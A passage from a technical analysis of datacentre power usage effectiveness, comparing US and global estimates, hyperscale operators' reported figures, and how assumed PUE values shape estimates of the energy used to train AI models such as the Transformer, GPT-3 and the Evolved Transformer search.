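| 2014 | 1.74* | 1.6 | – |
| 2018 | 1.59* | – | 1.55 |
| 2020 | 1.51 | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 1.4 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 1.45 |

The 2018 projection has been fairly accurate for PUE but less accurate for electricity use. Its current-trends scenario projected that US datacentres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, but the 2024 report estimates that they had already reached 76 TWh in 2018, as companies installed more servers, including the first large numbers for AI.

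The two estimates differ most for 2014, for which the later one is about 0.14 lower. For the later estimate, Shehabi and colleagues (2024) simulated the physics of 18 combinations of site and cooling system, instead of assigning a PUE to each size of site. They used weather records from 965 US stations and adjusted the results until they matched the ranges that operators report. They assumed that the equipment works as designed, but say this is rarely true, and give the example of air conditioners in one room, some adding moisture while others remove it. The real average in 2014 was therefore probably higher than 1.6.

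The report's second reason for the lower figure is that it now places fewer servers in hyperscale sites. That change alone would raise the average, so the simulation method must account for the difference. The 1.6 may also be rounded down, since the report puts infrastructure at 40% of all datacentre electricity in 2014, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.67.

Shehabi and colleagues (2024) attribute the fall in average PUE from 1.6 to 1.4 primarily to the growth of hyperscale and colocation sites, but this result depends heavily on how they built their model. They took the operating conditions for each kind of site from studies of the earlier years and used the middle of each range for the whole period to 2023. The PUE for a kind of site could therefore change only if its mix of cooling systems or locations changed, so the model would attribute most of the fall to the shift between kinds of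 site whether or not operators were also running their sites better. The 2018 model did include improvement, but its rate of 1% a year was an assumption. Neither study measured how much individual sites improved.

In the later US reports, the energy-weighted average fell only slightly between 2014 and 2018, when many well-known early deep-learning models appeared. The drop was 0.05 on the published averages, or about 0.1 if the 2014 value was really 1.67. Uptime's site average fell from 1.65 to 1.58 over the same period. The later US figures therefore don't support the idea that the energy-weighted average was dropping quickly while the site average stood still. The gap between the two seems to have opened mostly after 2018.

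The rise in the average from 1.4 in 2023 to 1.45 in 2024 probably reflects revised estimates rather than a real deterioration. Smith and colleagues lowered their estimates of how many AI chips had reached US datacentres and how heavily they were used. AI servers sit in the most efficient buildings, so a smaller estimate of their share of the energy raises the average. Rounding may also contribute.

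### What the averages include about AI

Smith and colleagues estimate that US facilities serving AI equipment had an average power usage effectiveness of 1.145 in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all datacentres. They expect the AI figure to fall to 1.136 by 2030. For a model trained at an average AI facility in 2024, the value of 1.1 that Morand and colleagues used would understate total energy by only about 4%.

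Nothing similar exists for the early 2010s. Shehabi and colleagues (2018) noted that only about 5% of the servers shipped worldwide in 2016 contained a GPU, and left GPUs out of their calculation of server power. In the 2024 report, the US server stock of 2014 contains no AI servers, and AI servers still used less than 2 TWh in 2017.

For the later reports, the researchers also assumed that all servers with GPUs or similar chips were split equally between hyperscale sites and large colocation sites. That is reasonable for 2023, when these servers used more than 40 TWh, but it leaves out any GPU in a university laboratory or a company's own server room. The national averages describe the ordinary servers that ran email, websites and business software.

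### The dispute over global totals

Not everyone accepts that global datacentre electricity use was nearly flat. Mytton and Ashtine collected 258 estimates from 46 publications and found that estimates for the same year could differ by a factor of ten, even after they excluded the most extreme.

Many of the high estimates come from extrapolation, which scales up a past estimate using a measure of demand such as internet traffic. Masanet and colleagues called the best-known examples "simplistic" because they overlook improvements in efficiency, the same fault that inflates the frozen-efficiency scenario. Mytton and Ashtine found no direct link between data volume and energy use, and pointed to network operators whose traffic jumped during the pandemic without a matching rise in electricity use.

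The Borderstep Institute, a German research organisation that also works bottom-up, presents a more serious challenge. The review includes an estimate from Borderstep's Ralph Hintemann that global use was 400 TWh in 2018, nearly twice the figure from Masanet and colleagues. Hintemann and a co-author had earlier estimated 223 TWh for 2010, not far from the 194 TWh in the other model. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how much electricity use grew.

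Differences in PUE cannot explain most of this gap. If the IT energy from Masanet and colleagues is right and their average PUE for 2018 was about 1.5, reaching 400 TWh would require a PUE of 2.9. That is higher than the 2.60 the US model gave server rooms in 2010 and far above any plausible world average for 2018. Even a PUE of 2.0 would raise the total only to 273 TWh. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the amount of equipment, its power use, or what counts as a datacentre.

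The estimates differ partly because Borderstep includes cryptocurrency mining and Masanet and colleagues do not, a difference Mytton and Ashtine point out. Mining sites have low overhead, with typical PUEs of 1.05 to 1.20 according to the 2024 Berkeley Lab report, so including them would raise total electricity use while lowering the energy-weighted PUE.

The dispute changes PUE's estimated share of the fall in energy per instance. If electricity use rose from 223 to 400 TWh while instances grew 6.5-fold, energy per instance fell by 72% instead of 84%. A 25% drop in PUE would then account for a little over a fifth of the fall, instead of one-sixth.

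A better reason to doubt the 25% itself is that about half of the world's hyperscale sites were in the US at the end of 2021. Mytton and Ashtine cite Hintemann's suggestion that this is why energy use kept rising elsewhere. If computing outside the US stayed in older buildings for longer, the move to hyperscale sites lowered average overhead less there. The European Code of Conduct data are consistent with this, since the sites approved from 2013 to 2016 still had an average PUE of 1.75. A model trained in Europe in 2014 may therefore have had more overhead than a US average would suggest.

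The bottom-up models that agree with each other are also not independent. Shehabi and Smith co-wrote the 2018 paper, the global study and both of the later Berkeley Lab reports, and Masanet and Koomey worked on the first three. The models also share data. Mytton and Ashtine found that 43% of the publications they reviewed relied on IDC and 30% on the network-equipment company Cisco, often through private reports that other researchers can't check. An error in IDC's server counts, or in how analysts divide servers among types of site, could therefore appear in all of these estimates.

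## The overhead reported by hyperscale operators

The 2018 US model used an assumed PUE for hyperscale sites. Some hyperscale operators have published PUEs based on electricity meter readings, which don't depend on server counts. Google and Facebook reported PUEs between 1.08 and 1.12 for every year from 2012 to 2018. They had little overhead left to remove at their own sites, so after 2012 they lowered the industry's average mainly by doing a larger share of its computing.

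### What the companies published

Google has the longest record. It reports a trailing twelve-month PUE, which evens out the seasons, and weights each site by energy use. The figure for the third quarter of 2008 was 1.21. *More computing, less power* (Hölzle, 2009), a post on Google's environmental blog, gave an overhead of 19% for the fourth quarter, or a PUE of 1.19. The quarterly record in Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* now gives 1.20 for that quarter.

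| Year | Google (year-end) | Facebook (annual) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.20 | – |
| 2009 | 1.19 | – |
| 2010 | 1.16 | – |
| 2011 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| 2012 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 2013 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 2014 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 2015 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 2016 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 2017 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2018 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Google's environmental reports (Google 2018, 2019) give the same values for 2017 and 2018, and its fleet average reached 1.09 in 2024. The Facebook (now Meta) column comes from the company's 2016 data sheet, except for the last two years, which come from Facebook (2020). Facebook's PUE rose slightly after 2014, possibly because the company was opening sites and new halls run partly empty.

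Few figures are available for the other two companies, Microsoft and Amazon. A Microsoft white paper (Microsoft, 2012) gave an average PUE of 1.40 across all the company's cloud sites in 2011 and set a goal of 1.125 for new ones by the end of 2012. eWeek later reported that new Microsoft datacentres were averaging 1.125. Microsoft does not seem to have published a fleet-wide average for any year from 2012 to 2018. Amazon published no global figure until December 2024, when it gave 1.15 for 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS global data centers achieved PUE of 1.15 in 2023* (2024).

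### How these sites cut their overhead

In an old-fashioned server room, air conditioners blow cold air into the same space that receives the servers' hot exhaust. The two mix, so the operator has to protect the hottest machines by chilling the air well below the temperature most machines need. Barriers between the cold and hot sides stop the mixing and let the operator supply warmer air. Ordinary operators also installed barriers and supplied warmer air.

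Large operators also let temperature and humidity vary more. For their US estimates, Shehabi and colleagues (2024) used three sets of limits from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. They applied the narrowest to closets and small server rooms, a wider set to mid-sized in-house and colocation sites, and the widest to hyperscale sites. With wider limits, outside air is suitable for cooling for more hours of the year.

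That lets operators turn off the chillers, the refrigeration machines that use most of the cooling energy at a conventional site. Fans bring in outside air when it is cool enough. On hot, dry days, water evaporating into the incoming air cools it further, and in some climates this removes the need for a chiller all year. Other sites cool water in outdoor towers or draw it from local sources, such as the seawater Google uses in Finland and the industrial canal water it uses in Belgium. Humid heat limits all these methods, and at the end of 2018 Google's site in Singapore had a PUE of 1.18, compared with 1.09 in Belgium.

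The remaining large item is backup power. Shehabi and colleagues put the efficiency of the UPS at these levels:

| Kind of site | UPS efficiency | Energy drawn per kWh delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Closets and small rooms | 77–85% | 1.18–1.30 kWh |
| Mid-sized in-house and colocation | 80–94% | 1.06–1.25 kWh |
| Hyperscale | 90–99% | 1.01–1.11 kWh |

The last column is one divided by the efficiency. A small site can lose more energy in its UPS than Google uses for all its overhead, and it must then remove the lost energy as heat. A UPS at the bottom of the hyperscale range, with 90% efficiency, would account for all of Google's overhead of 0.11, so Google's equipment must be considerably more than 90% efficient.

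Older buildings improved too. Microsoft's *What's Your PUE Strategy?* describes a site whose PUE improved by 25% after two years of work, which included painting the roof white and moving concrete walls that blocked airflow around the outdoor air-conditioning units. Google refitted the cooling at two of its older sites and lowered their quarterly PUEs from 1.22 and 1.19 in early 2011 to 1.14 a year later.

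In 2016 Google started using machine learning to recommend cooling settings, which its staff checked and applied. A later version changes the settings itself, within limits and under supervision. After some months at several sites, this automatic version was saving about 30% on average, presumably of cooling energy, according to Google's 2019 report. Even if cooling made up all the overhead at a site with a PUE of 1.11, a 30% saving would lower its PUE by only 0.03. Google's fleet average fell from 1.12 to 1.10 between the end of 2016 and the end of 2019, from all causes. Machine learning therefore came too late, and saved too little, to explain much of the industry's fall between 2012 and 2018.

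### The cost in water

Evaporative cooling consumes water but uses less electricity than air-cooled chillers. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US datacentres consumed 21 billion litres of water on site in 2014 and 66 billion in 2023. The datacentres' electricity use also roughly tripled, from about 60 to 176 TWh, so water use per kWh hardly changed while average PUE fell.

Power stations also consume water, about 4.5 litres for each kWh that US datacentres used in 2023. A site that lowers its PUE from 1.5 to 1.1 avoids 0.4 kWh for every kWh of computing, which saves about 1.8 litres at the power station. Facebook's datacentres used 0.27 litres on site per kWh of computing in 2018. On these averages, using water on site to lower PUE saves several times more water than it uses, but the saving does little for a dry town if the power station is somewhere wetter.

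Low overhead also doesn't always require more water on site. Facebook's data sheet for 2016 lists water and electricity for each location, which gives these rates:

| Facebook site, 2016 | Litres per kWh of electricity |
|---|---|
| Luleå, Sweden | 0.12 |
| Prineville, Oregon | 0.21 |
| Forest City, North Carolina | 0.39 |
| East Coast leased site | 1.26 |

The company's own buildings used between a tenth and a third as much water per kWh as the space it rented, where all the water was reclaimed. Climate affects water use too, since the site in northern Sweden used the least. According to eWeek, Microsoft's Dublin site, which relies on outside air, cut its cooling water to 1% of what a traditional datacentre needs.

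### How comparable the figures are

A fleet's average PUE can differ noticeably from the PUE of any one site. In 2013 Facebook put live readings from its Prineville site online, as The Next Web (2013) reported. The site's trailing PUE was 1.06, according to Datamation, compared with 1.09 for the whole company that year. Amazon's best site had a PUE of 1.04 in 2023, when the company's average was 1.15. *Environmentally-Conscious Cloud Orchestration Considering Geo-Distributed Data Centers* (2025) lists PUEs for Amazon's regions ranging from 1.08 in Melbourne to 1.5 in Hyderabad.

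Some published figures are design values. The 1.125 in Microsoft's white paper was a goal for new buildings, when the company's measured average was 1.40. A later Microsoft post gives 1.12 as the design PUE of its newest generation of datacentres. In its 2024 and 2025 financial years, Microsoft measured average PUEs of 1.16 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and between 1.25 and 1.28 for Asia Pacific. Those averages exclude sites that Microsoft doesn't fully own or that had run for less than twelve months.

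Google includes a wide range of energy uses in its overhead figures and has expanded that range twice. In 2011 it added natural gas and office electricity, and in late 2013 it added substations, transformers, water treatment plants, cafeterias and gyms. It recalculated only the 2013 values after the second change. The reported figures therefore understate how much Google improved between 2010 and 2013, and the 1.12 for 2012 covers fewer energy uses than the 1.12 for 2013.

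The choice of boundary changes PUE by only a few hundredths, but that is large next to an overhead of 0.12. Miller (2012), in *Google: Our PUE is Lower, and It's Scrupulous*, quotes Joe Kava, Google's head of datacentre operations, as saying that a simpler calculation would give 1.06 at the company's most efficient site. The best PUE at any Google site in 2011 was 1.11 over twelve months, or 1.08 in a single quarter, so the wide boundary added between 0.02 and 0.05. That could account for much of the gap between Google's 1.14 and Facebook's 1.08 in the same year, but this is a guess because Facebook's data sheets don't define its boundary.

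Google also leaves out sites until they have run for six months with an IT load of at least 5 MW. New sites can have high overhead even after they qualify. One reached a PUE of 1.33 in one quarter of 2009, and another averaged 1.31 over 2015 because it was running well below its design load. In early 2014 Google also stopped reporting its least efficient site, an old one with a PUE of about 1.2, because it had moved most of the computing elsewhere. The quarterly fleet average stayed at 1.11. These exclusions probably have little effect on the fleet average, because the sites carry little load. If a site with a PUE of 1.31 did 5% of the computing, it would raise an average of 1.12 to only 1.13. The exclusions matter much more when estimating the energy used by a job that ran at one of these sites.

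Google's comparisons with the rest of the industry are less careful. In its 2019 report, Google compares its 2018 average PUE of 1.11 with an industry average of 1.67 and concludes that its sites use about six times less overhead energy. The 1.67 matches Uptime's unusually high result for 2019. With Uptime's 1.58 for 2018, the ratio is about five. Uptime's average also counts every site equally, while Google's weights sites by energy use.

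### The leased sites in Facebook's figures

The largest omission is probably rented space. Hölzle wrote that Google's figure covered only datacentres that Google had designed. Leased sites used 62% of Facebook's datacentre electricity in 2012 and about 17% in 2018, and Facebook said in 2020 that it does not control building operations at those sites. A company-wide PUE of 1.09 in 2012 would have been nearly impossible with so much computing at leased sites, so the published figures almost certainly cover only the buildings Facebook owned.

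Suppose that the rented space had a PUE of 1.5, which is better than Uptime's average for 2012. With electricity in thousands of megawatt-hours, the company-wide PUE would be:

2012: 681 / (256/1.09 + 425/1.5) = 1.31

2018: 3,245 / (2,680/1.11 + 565/1.5) = 1.16

With an assumed value of 1.5, Facebook's overall overhead per unit of computing would have halved, while the PUE it published rose from 1.09 to 1.11. A higher assumed value would make the fall steeper. The fall would come entirely from the growth of Facebook's own buildings, which used ten times as much electricity in 2018 as in 2012.

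### How little was left to gain after 2012

Google's overhead fell from 0.21 kWh per kWh of computing in the third quarter of 2008 to 0.12 at the end of 2012 and 0.11 by the end of 2018. Nine-tenths of the fall had happened by the end of 2012. The fall from 2012 to 2018 cut the total energy for a given amount of computing by less than 1%. Even if the wider measurement boundary of 2013 masked a further improvement of 0.02, the saving would be below 3%.

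A change this small could hardly have moved the industry's average PUE. If sites like Google's had done 40% of all computing, lowering their PUE by 0.01 would have lowered the energy-weighted average by 0.004. Moving 10% of all computing from sites with a PUE of 1.8 to sites with a PUE of 1.11 would have lowered the average by 0.07, about 17 times as much. This agrees with the shift effect in the US model, and the evidence comes from metered PUEs instead of assumed ones.

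Microsoft is a partial exception. Its average was 1.40 in 2011, so it still had a lot of overhead to remove. Some of the reduction may have come from work on older buildings, but most of it probably came from new ones. If three-quarters of Microsoft's computing had moved to sites that met the 1.125 goal while the old sites stayed at 1.40, its average would have dropped to 1.19.

There is no evidence either way for Amazon before 2023. The claim that the largest operators had made most of their gains by 2012 is therefore well supported for the buildings that Google and Facebook ran themselves, but not for everything the big cloud companies operated. The US model's figure of 1.25 for hyperscale sites in 2010 looks reasonable as an average of such different companies, since it lies between Google's 1.16 for 2010 and Microsoft's 1.40 for 2011.

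## The overhead assumed in estimates of training energy

Google and Facebook publish the PUEs of their datacentres, so researchers can look up a reasonable value for a model trained in one of them. For most other models they have to choose a value, and their choices have ranged from 1.0 to 1.67. Using 1.67 instead of 1.0 raises an energy estimate by two-thirds, though mistakes elsewhere in the calculation have sometimes had far larger effects.

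### The formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out what is now the standard formula:

Energy in kWh = training hours × number of processors × average power per processor in watts × PUE ÷ 1,000

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, had used an equivalent version two years earlier. One of their examples was the larger version of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models have since adopted. Google trained it for 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the GPUs, the server's main processors and its memory drew 1,515 watts in total, and they used a PUE of 1.58:

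84 × 1,515 × 1.58 / 1,000 = 201 kWh

The computers account for 127 kWh of this and the overhead for the other 74.

PUE multiplies the other three terms because all the electricity a server uses, whether for a GPU, a memory chip or a fan, passes through the site's power equipment and ends up as heat. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, put those terms in brackets and count memory, network links and the rest of the server as part of the "processor". An estimate that leaves out memory therefore also leaves out the energy used to cool it.

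Multiplying by an annual PUE also means assuming that the job ran under average conditions. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) gives daily readings from the datacentre at its researchers' institution, where PUE averaged 1.05 in January 2020 and 1.49 in July. The same month-long training run would have needed 42% more energy in July than in January.

### Filling in the other terms

Researchers usually publish the type and number of processors and the training time. When they don't, an estimator can start from the number of arithmetic operations. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and told Patterson and colleagues that each V100 GPU performed 24.6 trillion operations a second. That comes to 3.5 million GPU-hours. The energy is the same whether OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs for 15 days or 1,000 GPUs for 21 weeks.

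A V100 can in theory perform 125 trillion operations a second. An estimator who used that figure instead of the measured speed would have arrived at a fifth of the correct energy, a larger error than any plausible mistake about PUE would cause.

Average power is harder to find, so many estimators use the chip's thermal design power (TDP) instead. Patterson and colleagues (2021) compared TDP with the measured power of the whole system, including memory, fans, network equipment and the host computer. The TPUs in the table are Google's AI chips.

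| Processor | TDP (watts) | Measured average per processor (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 280 | 221 |
| TPU v3 | 450 | 283 |
| P100 GPU | 300 | 271 |
| V100 GPU | 300 | 325 |

Using TDP would overstate the power of a TPU v3 by 59% and understate that of a V100 by 8%. The chip usually draws less than its maximum, but the measurements also include the rest of the server, which TDP leaves out, so the two errors partly offset each other. *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) cites an estimate that GPUs use about 70% of the power, the main processors 15% and memory 10%.

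Some estimators add a multiplier for the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its data on GPU clusters, multiplies TDP by 1.82, based on the specifications of a server with eight H100 GPUs. At 700 watts per GPU, this gives 10.2 kilowatts, the server's rated maximum. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), the highest reading from such a server was 8.4 kilowatts, during a test designed to load it fully. Using the rated maximum would therefore overestimate training energy by at least 21%, but it is reasonable for Epoch AI's purpose of estimating a cluster's peak demand.

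### The PUE values researchers have used

Strubell and colleagues took their power usage effectiveness of 1.58 from Uptime's 2018 survey and correctly described it as a global average, but Patterson and colleagues (2021) called it the US average. The figure also gives every site equal weight, regardless of how much energy each one uses.

Estimates still used a PUE of 1.58 well after 2018, partly because Uptime's average returned to that figure in 2023. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to models trained on Kaggle, which Google owns. If Kaggle's jobs run in Google's datacentres, where PUE averages about 1.1, the paper's estimates are more than 40% too high.

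Patterson's group, most of whom worked at Google, had better information. They used the PUE of the datacentre where each model ran, at the time it ran:

| Model | Datacentre | Date | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | Google, Georgia | December 2018 | 1.10 |
| T5 | Google, Taiwan | September 2019 | 1.12 |
| Meena | Google, Georgia | December 2019 | 1.09 |
| GShard-600B | Google, North Carolina | April 2020 | 1.09 |
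| Switch Transformer | Google, Georgia | October 2020 | 1.10 |
| GPT-3 | Microsoft | 2020 | 1.10 |

The Google values come from the company's published series. OpenAI provided the GPT-3 value privately, and it is close to Microsoft's design figure of 1.12 for its newest datacentres.

Where a cloud company publishes no PUE, Patterson and colleagues (2021) advise using the industry average. For GPT-3, that average, 1.59, would have given an estimate of about 1,860 MWh instead of the 1,287 MWh they published. A company that doesn't publish its PUE can still run efficient buildings, so the advice will usually give too high a figure for large cloud providers. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) lists PUEs of 1.11 for Google, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.3 for Alibaba's cloud, next to a world average of 1.59. The Amazon figure predates the company's first global PUE and may be a rough estimate,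 but it is probably much closer to the true value than 1.59.

Patterson and colleagues (2022) used a PUE of 1.60 for an average datacentre in 2017. They gave no source for it, but interpolating between Uptime's 1.65 for 2014 and 1.58 for 2018 gives the same figure. Their paper is an early case of researchers matching the PUE to the year of training.

Other researchers leave PUE out. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, estimated the emissions of 95 models published between 2012 and 2021. They wrote to the first author of each of 500 papers and got usable replies from about 15%. Their formula multiplies TDP, used as a proxy for power, by training time and the carbon intensity of the local grid. They explain that they lacked PUEs for the datacentres. Leaving out PUE is the same as setting it to 1.0, which on its own understates the energy used by every model trained in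 a datacentre.

An estimate can also count overhead twice. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reproduces a table that lists a PUE for each of four language models: 1.1 for GPT-3, 1.08 for DeepMind's Gopher, 1.09 for Meta's OPT and 1.2 for BLOOM. The energy figures for Gopher and BLOOM exclude overhead, but the 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 already includes it. Multiplying that figure by 1.1 again would give 1,416 MWh. Without overhead, GPT-3's figure is 1,170 MWh, which is comparable with those for Gopher and BLOOM.

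### Defaults in the calculators

Many researchers don't choose a PUE at all, because they use a software tool that supplies one. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues compared seven of these tools:

| Tool | Default PUE |
|---|---|
| Green Algorithms | 1.67 |
| Experiment-Impact-Tracker | 1.58 |
| CarbonTracker | 1.58 in its paper, 1.55 in its code |
| Eco2AI | 1 |
| CodeCarbon | None, except for cloud providers |
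| MLCO2 | None |
| Cumulator | None |

The defaults above 1 are Uptime averages from different years. The 1.67 in Green Algorithms is the unusually high 2019 value. For a job that uses 100 kWh of IT energy, Green Algorithms would report 167 kWh and Eco2AI would report 100 kWh, even if their estimates of hardware power were identical. For this reason, Bouza Heguerte and colleagues left PUE out when they compared the tools' readings.

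Users can change the default PUE in Green Algorithms, Eco2AI, CarbonTracker and Experiment-Impact-Tracker. When the PUE is unknown, Bouza Heguerte and colleagues recommend using 1.55, Uptime's average for 2022. They recommend 1 for a personal computer because it has no large cooling plant.

### Epoch AI's values by year

In its cluster data, Epoch AI uses a PUE that changes over time. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report put the average PUE of US datacentres at 1.43 in 2023 and that of specialised AI facilities at 1.14, a gap of 0.29. Epoch AI subtracts 0.29 from the national average for each year to estimate the PUE of AI sites.

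The subtraction is reasonable for recent years, but nobody has measured the gap for the early 2010s. The US average in 2014 was 1.6, so the same rule would give 1.31 for an AI site, while Google's average was 1.12. The rule would therefore overstate the energy used to train a model at Google that year by about 17%, and would probably understate it for a model trained in a university server room.

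The choice of overhead matters less for the clusters, which date mostly from 2019 onwards. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the cluster data, found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Falling PUE contributed less than 5% a year, and better chips accounted for most of the rest.

Epoch AI also publishes power draws for individual models going back to 2011, in which the multiplier seems nearly constant. Oxford researchers trained VGG16, an image-recognition model from 2014, on four GPUs with a TDP of 250 watts each. Epoch AI lists its power as 1,900 watts, or 1.9 times the chips' combined TDP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 16,400 GPUs with a TDP of 700 watts each, or 11.5 megawatts in total. Epoch AI lists its power as 22 megawatts, again 1.9 times the combined TDP.

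This multiplier has to cover both the rest of the server and the site's overhead. If the PUE within it had fallen from 1.31 to 1.14, the multiplier would have fallen by 13%, which would still show after rounding. A rising allowance for other server parts could have offset the fall, but a nearly constant overhead is the simpler explanation. The two examples are only an indirect check on the method.

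For planned datacentres, Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE" of 1.4, the average of 1.44 from Uptime and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figure is for a site at its maximum load, when it needs the most cooling. It helps in working out how large a power connection the site needs, but would overstate the energy of a training run that lasted for months.

### Recalculating the Evolved Transformer search

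The best-known dispute over training energy concerns a neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate models and keeps the best designs. Google researchers ran one in 2018 to find the Evolved Transformer, a faster version of the Transformer. The search tried 15,000 candidates over 979 million training steps. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that it used 656,347 kWh and emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars became famous. Patterson and colleagues (2021) put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Both groups used almost the same carbon intensity, so their energy estimates differ by about the same factor.

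Most of the gap came from a misunderstanding about the size of the search. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step trained the larger Transformer on eight GPUs. The Google researchers had used a small stand-in task that trained the smaller Transformer on batches one-eighth the size. The smaller model cut the energy per step by a factor of 2.3, and the smaller batches needed one GPU instead of eight. Together these changes reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Patterson's group, which included researchers who had worked on the search, admitted that the details were scattered across several parts of the original paper.

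Strubell and colleagues also assumed P100 GPUs, but the search ran on TPU v2 chips, which needed 32,633 hours instead of about 117,500. Each TPU drew slightly more power, 208 watts against an assumed 189, so the change in hardware lowers the energy estimate by a factor of 3.3. The Georgia datacentre had a PUE of 1.10, not the assumed 1.58, which lowers the estimate by a further factor of 1.44.

| Correction, applied in order | Energy (kWh) | Reduction |
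|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 656,300 | – |
| Actual size of the search | 35,200 | 18.7 times |
| Actual chips | 10,700 | 3.3 times |
| Actual PUE | 7,500 | 1.44 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the size of the search accounts for 65% of the gap, the hardware for 27% and PUE for 8%. The order of the corrections does not affect these shares, but it changes how many kilowatt-hours each correction removes. Correcting PUE last removes about 3,300 kWh, while correcting it first would have removed about 199,000 kWh because the overhead would have applied to a greatly overestimated amount of computing.

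In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues combined the effects of the chips and the datacentre into a single factor of 5. Most of it came from the chips, though readers could easily attribute it to an efficient building.

Strubell and colleagues' estimate for training the Transformer itself was much closer. They had sampled power on a different GPU, the Titan X, and arrived at 189 watts per GPU, including its share of the processors and memory. Patterson's group measured an average of 271 watts for a P100 system, with fans and network equipment included. Multiplying each by the PUE that goes with it gives almost the same answer:

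189 × 1.58 = 299 watts

271 × 1.10 = 298 watts

The overstated overhead offset the understated server power. For the larger Transformer, Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts per GPU and calculated 221 kWh at Google's Iowa datacentre, compared with 201 kWh in the original estimate. Correcting only the PUE would have lowered the original estimate to about 141 kWh, further from the calculated figure. Anyone replacing an old PUE should therefore also check what the power figure covers.

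### Errors in both directions

The search shows that assuming an industry-average PUE can overstate the energy of a model trained at a hyperscale site. Assuming a hyperscale PUE understates the energy if the model was trained somewhere less efficient. The table gives the error in total energy under the two most common assumptions for three possible sites. The least efficient site has a PUE of 2.0, the value Bashroush and Lawrence chose for an average in-house datacentre.

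| Actual PUE | Error if the estimator assumes 1.10 | Error if the estimator assumes 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | None | 44% too high |
| 1.58 | 30% too low | None |
| 2.00 | 45% too low | 21% too low |

Strubell and colleagues' own work includes a likely example of a less efficient site. They analysed the logs of a language model that Strubell and others had developed in 2018, which took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. All the jobs ran on Titan X and M40 GPUs, 72% of them on the Titan X. The big cloud companies did not generally rent out this desktop graphics card, so the machines were probably in-house. The overhead factor of 1.58 may have been too low for those jobs, though it was too high for the Google models in the same paper.

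## How a constant overhead distorts estimates for early models

An estimator who picks the wrong PUE for one model gets that model's energy wrong by a fixed percentage. A trend compares models from different years, so it also matters whether the error is the same in every year. The case against using one modern PUE throughout goes like this:

1. The average PUE of datacentres fell during the 2010s.
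2. People trained early models at sites whose PUE was close to the average of the time.
3. Estimates of training energy apply a modern PUE to every model, whatever its date.
4. The estimates therefore understate the energy used for early models and overstate how fast training energy has grown.

Morand and colleagues raised this problem with their own 2024 study, which used a PUE of 1.1 for every model in Epoch AI's database. *The Environmental Impacts of Machine Learning Training Keep Rising Evidencing Rebound Effect* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) replaced the constant with a PUE that falls from 2010 to 2018. Its 2026 revision for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is titled *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*.

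### How much the average fell, and when

Operator surveys and equipment-based models both show that average PUE fell, but by different amounts. From 2012 to 2018, it fell 12% to 16% in Uptime's surveys and roughly 19% in the global model by Masanet's group.

Morand and colleagues date the fall from 2012 in both studies, but the model they cite starts in 2010, as Koomey and Masanet and Lei state in their summaries. This error makes the improvement look faster than it was. A 25% fall is 3.5% a year over eight years, but would be 4.7% a year over six. Morand and colleagues used the right dates to calculate the falling PUE in their later study, although its text still mentions 2012.

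### Where people trained early models

We can't tell from the averages whether early models ran at average sites. In 2024, Morand and colleagues wrote that they lacked this information, so they assumed that every model came from a hyperscale datacentre. In their later study, they assumed a mixture of sites in 2010 and only hyperscale sites from 2018. Neither assumption is based on evidence about particular models.

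The error depends on where a model was trained. A constant overhead factor of 1.1 was almost exactly right for a team in one of Google's datacentres and probably far too low for one with its own server room. Any correction calculated from an average assumes that early models were, on the whole, trained at average sites.

### The PUE values in the two studies

For their 2024 study, Morand and colleagues used a July 2024 copy of Epoch AI's database, which listed 825 AI systems, and could estimate training time for 205 of them. They chose values that suit hyperscale datacentres, partly from information published by Meta. Their constant PUE of 1.1 matches what Facebook reported for its own buildings. They list as a limitation that the constant masks an "increase in PUE over the last decade", but they must mean a decrease.

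Some estimates apply a modern PUE, but others do not. Strubell and colleagues used the survey average at the time, and Patterson's group used the PUE of each building.

For the later study, Morand and colleagues used a newer, February 2025 copy of the database, which had 897 models, and estimated training time for 234 of them. They set the PUE at 1.75 for 2010 and 1.2 from 2018 onwards, and assumed it fell linearly in between. Their worked example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They estimated that its training took 57 million GPU-hours and that the servers used 27.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Because the model came after 2018, they added a fifth for overhead, about 5.4 GWh, for a total of 32.8 GWh. With a PUE of 1.1, the total would have been 30.1 GWh.

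### Where the 1.75 comes from

Morand and colleagues divided datacentres into traditional, cloud and hyperscale sites, assumed equal shares, and averaged the 2010 PUEs in data from Masanet's group to get 1.75. They note that this is close to the average for cloud sites alone.

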